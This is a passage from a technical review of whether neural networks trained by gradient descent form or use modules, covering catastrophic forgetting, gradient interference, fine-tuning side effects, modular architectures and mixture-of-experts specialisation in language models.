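Ellefsen and colleagues also let the best networks learn the winter foods for 50 days and then switched to summer for 20. Networks evolved with a connection cost kept more of their winter knowledge and learned the summer foods better than networks evolved without one. They knew more associations and forgot a smaller share of them, though the number they forgot was not significantly lower.

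It is less clear that modularity reduced the forgetting. Networks with the connection cost had a median modularity score Q of 0.25 and a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 0.20 and 82 for those without it. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity itself may have reduced forgetting. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* also points out that the networks did not develop different modules for different tasks. Some networks did separate the reward and punishment signals from the food inputs, including 31 per cent of those with a connection cost and 4 per cent of those without.

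This is weak evidence about gradient descent for several reasons. The networks had ten inputs and at most 150 connections, and summer and winter foods used separate inputs, which made separation easy. The weights changed by a Hebbian rule, which depends on the activity of the two units a connection joins. Special neurons, which have no counterpart in gradient descent, could turn this learning up or down for particular connections, and the table shows that neither kind of network did well without them. Evolution also selected networks for their performance over their whole lifetime, so it could favour retention directly.

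### Rare tasks wait for common ones

To study interference under gradient-based training, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, used Adam to train a small network on two parity tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether exactly one of two particular bits was 1. The tasks used different bits and had frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although it would have taken ten times as long if learning speed were proportional to frequency. However, the network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one.

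A simplified model explains the delay. Each task has its own direction in weight space, perpendicular to the others, and the network's skill at a task is how far the weights have moved along that direction. With plain gradient descent, the tasks don't affect each other, and the time to learn each one is proportional to 1/frequency. Sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether the weight goes up or down. The common task has the larger gradient, which determines almost every sign until the network has learned that task. The network then takes full-sized steps on the rare task and finishes learning it at about twice the time the common task took. Adam's behaviour is between that of plain and sign gradient descent.

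The optimiser therefore makes tasks compete even though their directions are perpendicular. But this competition delays new learning and doesn't erase old learning. In a further simplification, the unlearned fraction uᵢ of a task with frequency pᵢ falls at the rate

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

where N₀ stands for effort that noise wastes. Dividing one task's equation by another's gives u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁). When the network has learned 99 per cent of the common task, it has learned 37 per cent of a task one-tenth as frequent, but only 4.5 per cent of a task one-hundredth as frequent.

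The result is encouraging for moderately rare inputs, but it doesn't extend to very rare ones. In this model, noise adds N₀ ln 2/p to the time needed to learn half of a task, measured in units of the time a single task needs without waste. With N₀ = 0.003, which fits one of the simulations, this adds 0.02 units for p = 0.1 and about 2,000 units for p = 0.000001. At such low frequencies, learning time is again proportional to 1/frequency. The factor-of-two delay also depends on the common task's gradient fading. In language models, common text keeps producing errors, so rare inputs may have to compete with it throughout training.

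Interference does more harm when there are too many tasks for each to change the weights in a direction perpendicular to all the others. In simulations with 10 weights and up to 100 tasks, Liu and colleagues found that some skills became worse than random guessing because stronger skills pushed the weights in the wrong direction for them.

They also tested whether separate weights would help. A network had to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99 per cent of the examples. In a dense network, the rarer task took at least twice as long to learn as the common one in almost all of 100 runs. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, the tasks took about the same time in most runs. But in the simplified model, modularity helped only later in training. Early on, modular networks had higher losses because they used fewer weights for frequent tasks.

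A delay before a network learns a task can also be a sign that it is reusing what it learned from other tasks. In another experiment, the network learned the parities of two pairs of bits and then the parity of all four together. It began to learn the four-bit task just after it had finished the pairs. When the third task used four unrelated bits instead, learning took much longer, so the network had evidently used the pairs to learn the parity of all four.

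### Opposing gradients in language models

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how far gains on some text cancel losses on other text. They trained language models with 14 million to 472 million weights and compared the loss on each token at one step with its loss after twice as many steps. If Δℓᵢ is the change for token i, the cancellation is

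D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if gains and losses balance exactly. It rose from 0.5 to 0.95 as progress slowed abruptly, typically after about 5,000 steps. Improvements therefore fell from 75 per cent of the total change to 52.5 per cent. This increase in cancellation alone cut progress by a factor of ten. The individual changes also became smaller, which cut progress by a factor of only 1.5.

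After the slowdown, the slopes predicted the changes in individual losses almost exactly, and the loss landscape along the updates became flatter. So the interference in these models came mainly from opposing gradients, not from steps that overshot because of curvature, even though curvature was the best explanation of why changes to tightly coupled parts might be slow.

Mircea and colleagues measured gradients and losses for whole models, but did not measure dependence between parts. Gradients from different examples can cancel even when a model's parts aren't entangled. For example, if one word follows a certain context 70 per cent of the time and another follows it 30 per cent of the time, a model may predict exactly these probabilities. Each example of the common word then pushes the common word's score up by 0.3, and each example of the other word pushes it down by 0.7. The average push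 is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so cancellation would be complete even in a perfectly modular model.

Some of the cancellation seems to come from limited capacity, because larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown and kept improving faster than smaller ones. In the larger models, the gradients for different tokens partly agreed on more weights.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning (2026)* analyses conflict in individual weights. For each weight, it multiplies the gradient for data the model already handles by the gradient for new data. It calls the weight conflicting if the product is negative and collaborative if it is positive, and attributes forgetting to the conflicting weights. To first order, this attribution follows from the definition, because the products add up to the dot product in the interference formula. The result would bear on modularity only if the conflicting weights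 formed groups with distinct functions.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, tests more directly whether shared parts cause damage. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage and translating from English to French. For each task, they estimated which 400 connections between components mattered most. Disrupting these connections reduced performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random ones.

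Training on one kind of task usually reduced performance on the others. Li and colleagues report that performance tended to fall more when the two tasks shared more of their important connections. But the 24 results they list for the largest model, Llama-2-7B, give a weak negative rank correlation, about −0.2, between the share of connections in common and the drop in performance. The table shows three results for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, tested on the same set of questions each time.

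| Fine-tuned on | Important connections shared with the test task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions | 31.75% | +312% |
| Translation | 31.25% | −13% |
| Sentiment | 32.25% | −90% |

The overlap is almost the same in all three rows, but the effects are very different. So whether sharing helps or harms depends on what the new task requires the shared parts to do.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence that changing shared components causes some of the forgetting. They froze the components that two tasks had in common and trained the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations of model and tasks, the model scored between 2 and 84 per cent higher on the other task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test freezing an equal number of unshared components, so part of the gain may have come from changing less of the model.

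In Llama-3.2-1B, the drop in scores depended more on the task used for fine-tuning than on the overlap. Fine-tuning on sentiment reduced scores on the other kinds of task by 53 to 99 per cent, while fine-tuning on translation or questions reduced them by 2 to 29 per cent. A sentiment task has only two possible answers, and the model may have become so inclined to give one of them that its scores no longer reflected what it still knew.

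### Facts that disappear and return

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show that a model can retain knowledge after it stops using it. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it only on new people. When the new facts resembled both sets, recall of both declined slowly. When they resembled only B, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then declined slowly.

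To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a small memory network that stores each fact as a link from a key, which represents the subject, to an answer. Every key has the form

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is the same for all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A gradient step on a new fact moves the internal state for an old one in proportion to the dot product of their keys. In a wide network, the fact-specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so this product is close to α. All the old facts therefore move together, towards the kinds of answer that the new facts have in common.

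The answers in set A are of a different kind, so the network stops giving them. But the old facts hardly move relative to one another. Even when performance on A was lowest, the network still ranked the correct answer first among answers of the right kind for most facts in A.

Recovery of the old facts depends on a normalisation layer, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shift common to all the states shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes those harder to tell apart too, so training reverses it. The small model without normalisation never recovered the old facts.

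The same equation predicts the side effects of editing one fact by gradient descent. If α is 0.5, learning a new fact moves the internal state for an old fact half as far as it moves the state for the new one. If the keys share nothing and have 1,000 dimensions, the old state typically moves only about 3 per cent as far. These figures come from the small model, not from measurements of edits in language models.

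Interventions also supported the account. Subtracting the common shift prevented the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. At the same accuracy on new facts, this model recalled more old facts than the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

The interventions traced most of the sudden loss to one direction that all the facts share, whereas a behavioural test alone would have suggested that training on a narrow set of facts had destroyed much of what the model knew. A broad change in behaviour after narrow fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model's parts depend densely on one another. The later decline fits the interference argument better, because the model's answer for each old fact drifts towards the answers for new facts with similar keys, and these small changes accumulate.

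### Protection without separate parts

A wide network can limit interference without modules when its keys are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Each memory can therefore use all the weights and still hardly disturb the others. This protection weakens when memories share a component, when small disturbances accumulate, or when the optimiser changes the direction of the update, as sign gradient descent does.

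Redundancy protects against random disturbances, such as those from dropout, because averaging several copies of a signal reduces them. Averaging doesn't help if all the copies shift the same way, as in Palit and colleagues' common shift.

Smaller steps may not reduce the total disruption. For an input that the network already fits, halving the step length cuts the damage from one step to a quarter, but training then needs more steps, and the shifts in output add up. In the earlier two-weight example with A = (1, 0.5) and B = (0, 1), learning A alone eventually shifts B's output by 0.4 at any small step size.

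Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, is more effective. If every step in that example trains on A and B equally, B's output shifts by at most 0.17 and then returns to its correct value. If B gets a tenth of A's weight, the shift reaches 0.33 but is still temporary. Language-model pretraining normally mixes its data, which automatically protects common inputs but does little for very rare ones. Ellefsen and colleagues object that replay requires storing old examples and is unrealistic for animals, which don't meet all their problems at once.

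### Does interference change a network's structure?

The best evidence on this question comes from the evolved networks, and it weighs against the argument for modules. All of the networks were exposed to the same alternating seasons. Those evolved without a connection cost clearly showed interference, and selection favoured networks that retained more of what they had learned. Yet after 20,000 generations, the networks without the cost were still less modular than those with it and had more than twice as many connections. In this experiment, interference was not enough to produce modules, even with selection for retention.

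In *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity*, Gan and Lei (2025) added a penalty for gradient conflict to the loss so that conflict changes the network's structure. Their network contains several experts, which are subnetworks that draw on a shared pool of units. A trainable weight Aᵢⱼ sets how strongly expert i uses the units initially assigned to expert j. The conflict score Cᵢⱼ is positive when the gradients of the two experts oppose each other on units they share. The penalty is proportional to AᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, so gradient descent lowers Aᵢⱼ while the conflict lasts.

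Gan and Lei report that specialised experts formed on a mixture of three small image datasets. But each expert started with a strong preference for its own block of units, so the network was already partly divided before training. The loss also included a conflict penalty, which an ordinary loss does not. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can respond to interference when the loss measures it, but not that it does so in ordinary training.

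The language-model studies don't settle the question. Mircea and colleagues found that cancellation between tokens rose during training and stayed high, whereas it might be expected to fall if interference steadily separated a model's parts. However, unpredictable text could have hidden a fall. Li and colleagues compared the important components of different tasks, but didn't test whether conflict made those components separate over time. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, modular networks had higher losses early in training, which also suggests that gradient descent may begin with shared weights and have to separate them later.

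Another limitation of fine-tuning experiments is that they never resume training on the old task, which would push the weights back. The two-weight examples show what could happen if training kept returning to it. Suppose the model trains on A until it fits A, then training on B repairs the damage, and the cycle repeats.

| Training on A | Shift in B's output with A = (1, 0.5), B = (0, 1) | Shift in B's output with A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) |
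|---|---|---|
| First time | 0.4 | 1 |
| Second time | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Third time | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Final change in weights | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

Forgetting fades in both cases, but only the change in the middle column avoids the weights that B uses, so a network that forgets less each time has not necessarily become more modular. To test whether interference produces modules, researchers would have to repeatedly reintroduce old tasks and check, as forgetting fades, whether they can remove one task without harming the other.

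## When modules are built in, does gradient descent use them?

The evidence that interference produces modules is weak, but gradient descent might still make good use of modules that a designer supplies. Jarvis and colleagues point out that a modular architecture doesn't guarantee that its modules will specialise. If gradient descent strongly favours modular solutions, though, specialisation should be easy when the task splits into separate subtasks, because training only has to match modules to subtasks.

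### Two linked modules

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) extended their earlier experiment with two modules. Each module receives one handwritten digit and only needs to send the other module whether that digit is odd or even. They reduced the size of each module from 100 units to 25.

To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman trained separate classifiers to identify each of the two digits from each module's activity. They rescaled the classifiers' accuracy so that chance counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1. For each module, they then subtracted the second digit's score from the first's. The network's specialisation score is half the gap between the two modules' results. For example, if the classifiers identify each module's own digit 95 per cent of the time and the other digit 50 per cent of the time, the network scores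 0.5.

As before, specialisation was weak even above Q = 0.4. At Q = 0.4, modules of this size have about 69 of the 625 possible links in each direction, far more than are needed to carry one bit.

The score measures what information a module holds, not where the network computed it. When each module receives only one digit, any information it holds about the other must have come through the links. Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at every time step, and found that it dropped as soon as densely linked modules began to communicate. If the images contained fresh noise at every step, which made continued communication useful, specialisation kept falling. So the early processing was separate, as the wiring required, but the modules then shared much more than the task needed. This fits the earlier argument that gradient descent uses any connection that lowers the loss.

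In a harder test, both modules received both digits, so the wiring no longer determined which digit each module should recognise. Specialisation was much lower and depended mainly on module size, appearing when the modules became too small for one to recognise both digits. Training seems to have divided the work because a single module couldn't do all of it, which is a weaker tendency than preferring to divide it.

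Specialisation also depended on the data. It was low when the two digits were often the same, because each digit was then informative about the other. It was stronger when the researchers replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set. A bottleneck of five units before the output also increased specialisation.

Separate outputs had the opposite effect. In that design, the more confident module's output became the network's answer, and the loss depended only on that output. One module often ended up supplying every answer, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that such small networks and simple tasks may hide specialisation that would appear elsewhere. They may also have missed specialised groups of units that spanned the two modules.

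### Assigning rules to modules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested assignment on a larger scale, with about 20,000 trained networks. In the simplest version of their task, each example contains two numbers and a label c that says which rule applies. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

so each rule is a different weighted sum. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular networks had one module for each. Their output was Σ p_m ŷ_m, where ŷ_m is the answer of module m and p_m is its share of the final answer.

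The modular networks differed in what determined the shares. In the standard design, each module calculated a score from the numbers and the rule label. In a second design, a separate gate set the shares from the label alone, so the numbers couldn't interfere. In a third, the researchers fixed the shares so that each rule had its own module. They compared these with a monolithic network, which had no separate modules.

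With enough capacity, the trained modular networks could represent the same solution as those with the fixed assignment. Every training step used new examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to overfit. Any gap between these designs must therefore come mainly from which solutions training found.

In classification tasks with feedforward modules, networks with the right assignment performed best in 76 per cent of comparisons. Those with a separate gate came first in 18 per cent, standard modular networks in 6 per cent and monolithic networks in none. When Mittal and colleagues compared only standard modular and monolithic networks, the modular ones won about 90 per cent of the time, though often by a small margin. The right assignment helped most when there were many rules. With only a few, monolithic networks often did about as well as the others.

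One cause of the gap is *collapse*, in which a few modules do most of the work and others do little or none. For R equally common rules, one of the study's measures of collapse is

1 − R · min p(m)

where p(m) is the average share of module m, and the minimum picks out the least-used module. A network can avoid collapse without specialising, however, because every module might contribute a little to every rule. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. The table applies both measures to a network with four rules and four modules.

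| Assignment | Collapse (0 is best) | Lack of specialisation (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module handles two rules and another is never used | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

Trained networks specialised more than networks with random shares, but far less than those with the fixed assignment. They also showed collapse, and both the weak specialisation and the collapse got worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the gate just the rule label helped only slightly. The gate then had exactly the information it needed, and training still didn't produce the right assignment, which is strong evidence against a general bias towards modules.

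### How a few modules take over

A short calculation suggests why collapse happens. The gradient that reaches module m is multiplied by its share p_m. Suppose two modules give the same answer at first, but have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The first then learns 1.5 times as fast. If the loss is half the squared error and a softmax (a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1) sets the shares, each step changes the score of module m in proportion to

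p_m(ŷ_m − ŷ)(y − ŷ)

where ŷ is the network's answer and y is the correct one. Once the first module's answer is closer to the correct one, its share rises, and it learns faster still. A module whose share has fallen to 0.01 receives a hundredth of the gradient it would receive at full share, so it can hardly catch up. Since every module sees the rule label, the leading module can also learn rules that the others could have handled.

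Designers can avoid this problem by imposing the assignment. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, trained recurrent networks to report whether the last N bits of a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and raised N by one whenever a network mastered the current task. The modular networks gained a new module each time, which started as a copy of the previous module and received its output. All earlier modules stayed frozen.

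With at least ten units per module, these networks mastered a new value of N in every pass through training, and one reached N = 200. Non-modular networks with a similar number of trainable weights levelled off much sooner. But the modular networks also benefited from copying and freezing, while the non-modular ones stored everything they had learned earlier in weights that were still changing. The comparison shows how useful a suitable assignment can be when gradient descent does not have to find it.

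### How much data the right modules could save

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculated how much the right modules could reduce the need for data. They consider targets of the form

y(x) = (1/√k) Σ y_j(U_jᵀx)

where x has m dimensions and each U_j reduces it to b numbers. With b = 1, for example, one part of the target might depend only on x₁ + x₂ and another only on x₃ − x₁.

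Their theory treats a network's output as linear in its parameters. The share of the target's variance that a monolithic network with p parameters can't capture is then

(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m))

where Ω is a constant. For a modular network, b replaces m. With 1,000 parameters and Ω = 1.57, the value that Boopathy and colleagues fitted to their experiments, the formula gives these shares:

| Input dimensions | Variance missed by a monolithic network | Variance missed by a modular network with b = 1 |
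|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 48% | 1% |
| 9 | 89% | 1% |

Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with m for monolithic networks but doesn't depend on m for modular ones. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the proof assumes that p is greater than mb, and the loss stops depending on m only when there are more training values than parameters. Modular networks therefore need data that grows at least in proportion to m, though proportional growth is still far slower than exponential.

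The exponential growth for monolithic networks is partly assumed, because the researchers chose a formula in which the number of ways the target can vary rises exponentially with m. They cite earlier theory to support this choice, and the trends in their trained networks broadly matched the predictions. They also assume that the features behave like independent random numbers, that the modules' outputs are added together, and that the network has the same modular form as the target.

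Linearity is the most important assumption here. It makes finding the right projections U_j a simple fitting problem, but in a real network finding them may be the hardest part. For instance, Qian and colleagues found that a network that had to discover its modules from data needed exponentially more examples as the number of inputs grew.

### A rule for finding the modules

Boopathy and colleagues tested the theory on sums of sine waves, where each part of the target varied along one direction in the input. Modular networks trained from random weights needed more data than monolithic ones to reach the same test error. So gradient descent can fail to find a solution even when that solution is far better than the alternatives and fits the architecture exactly.

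Their remedy is to choose the starting projections before training on the task. If two inputs look alike after a projection but have different answers, only large weights can tell them apart. The rule therefore adjusts the projection to minimise

yᵀK⁻¹y

where y lists the training answers and each entry of the matrix K measures how similar two inputs look after the projection. The result is the squared size of the smallest weights that fit all the answers.

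Suppose there are only two inputs, with similarity s, where identical inputs score 1. If their answers are 1 and −1, the expression equals 2/(1 − s), which is 20 for s = 0.9 and 2.2 for s = 0.1. If both answers are 1, it equals 2/(1 + s), which is 1.05 for s = 0.9 and 1.8 for s = 0.1. The rule favours projections that separate inputs with different answers and bring together inputs with the same answer. The method repeats the search from a new random start for each module, then trains the network on the task as usual.

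On the sine waves, networks that started this way needed less data than the other two. Their projections were already close to the true directions before training on the task. Letting these projections change during training gave much better results than freezing them, so ordinary gradient descent can refine modules that are nearly right. The rule also uses gradient descent, but with a different objective, so the failure comes from combining the ordinary loss with random starting weights.

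Even that combination doesn't always fail. In another task, networks classified several small photographs at once. With six photographs in combinations of classes that never occurred in training, accuracy was 42.6 per cent for monolithic networks, 45.3 per cent for ordinary modular ones and 49.9 per cent with the new rule. The researchers displayed the weights of one module after ordinary training, and it was sensitive mostly to a single photograph.

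Two features of this task may have made the right division easier to find. The photographs occupied separate blocks of the input and varied independently, whereas the sine waves ran in arbitrary directions that mixed all the inputs. The modules also shared most of their weights, so the network didn't have to learn to recognise the same objects separately at each position.

On a version of the sine task with nonlinear projections, ordinary modular networks also had a lower average error than monolithic ones (0.56 compared with 1.30). The new rule reduced the modular networks' error to 0.39, but with only five trials, the improvement is about as large as its uncertainty. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that the rule didn't remove the dependence on dimension in practice, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

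### Experts in language models

Many large language models now have built-in modules. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). It sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. Developers adopted this design mainly because it needs less computation per token than running every expert.

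In the networks that Mittal and colleagues trained, every module contributed to every answer. In a mixture-of-experts layer, by contrast, an expert that doesn't process a token receives no gradient through its own output for that token. This protects the expert from interference, but it also makes some specialisation almost automatic. Even a router with random weights tends to give similar scores to similar tokens, so each expert would train on a related group of tokens from the start. Specialised experts are therefore weaker evidence of a bias towards modules than they would be if every expert had trained on every token.

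Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared such models with ordinary dense ones in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, and checked how well a simple classifier could detect each concept from one or a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough in the experts, while dense models typically needed several. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, had less clearly specialised neurons than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

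Some of this difference may come from the router, which had already done part of the sorting because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens it received. But a model with 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion also did better than a related dense model with 7 billion, so total parameter count doesn't explain the result.

### What experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens and grammatical patterns. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. To label an expert, they found texts on which it was highly active and had a language model describe what the texts had in common. A second model then tested the description on new examples.

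*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe a model's activity with a few features at a time, and calculates how much each expert contributes to each feature. For example, some experts contributed mainly to features of front-end web code rather than code in general.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) instead argues that models rely on a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across subjects. It also cites earlier findings that experts often serve several unrelated purposes and that routing matches human categories only weakly. These views are partly compatible. An expert that closes brackets would be active in mathematics, programming and physics, so a comparison by subject could miss its narrow role. But if a few experts handle much of the computation for every kind of text,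 the model is closer to collapse than to a division of labour.

### Load balancing

Routers are vulnerable to collapse for the same reason as other gates, since experts that receive more tokens get more training. Mittal and colleagues mention load balancing as a possible remedy. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts language model from 2021, added a penalty proportional to

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The expression equals 1 when the router spreads tokens evenly and N when one expert receives everything.

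Random routing would also spread tokens evenly across experts, so an even spread doesn't imply specialisation. Load balancing can also work against specialisation. Suppose a layer has eight experts, each token goes to one of them, and 40 per cent of tokens need the same operation. If every expert must receive 12.5 per cent of the tokens, the layer has to divide that operation among at least four experts. A weak penalty would allow some imbalance, so the effect should depend on the penalty's strength.

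How experts specialise also depends on other details of training. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of router in models with 256 experts. With both, the experts received more closely related tokens when training began with one expert per token before moving to four than when it began with two. The paper attributes the specialisation to the training recipe rather than the type of router.

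### Does removing an expert remove one ability?

Knowing when an expert is active doesn't show that the model needs it for those inputs. Herbst and colleagues support their labels with attribution, which estimates how much an expert's output directly raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. Attribution is closer to a causal test, but it doesn't measure what later layers do with the output or whether other experts could replace the expert.

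The overlap between experts suggests that removing one would rarely eliminate certain abilities without affecting others. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, most pairs of experts shared almost none of the features to which they contributed most, but only about half of each expert's features belonged to it alone. Removing an expert might therefore eliminate some narrow abilities and only weaken others. *The Illusion of Specialization* mentions research on "super experts", a small group of unusually active experts. Removing one of these could harm many abilities.

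A double dissociation, for example between closing brackets in LaTeX and an unrelated ability, would be much stronger evidence. Researchers would also have to test the model with and without letting the router choose a replacement for the removed expert. If the ability survives only when another expert takes over, the model has a backup for that module. If it survives either way, the expert was not essential for the ability it was labelled with.
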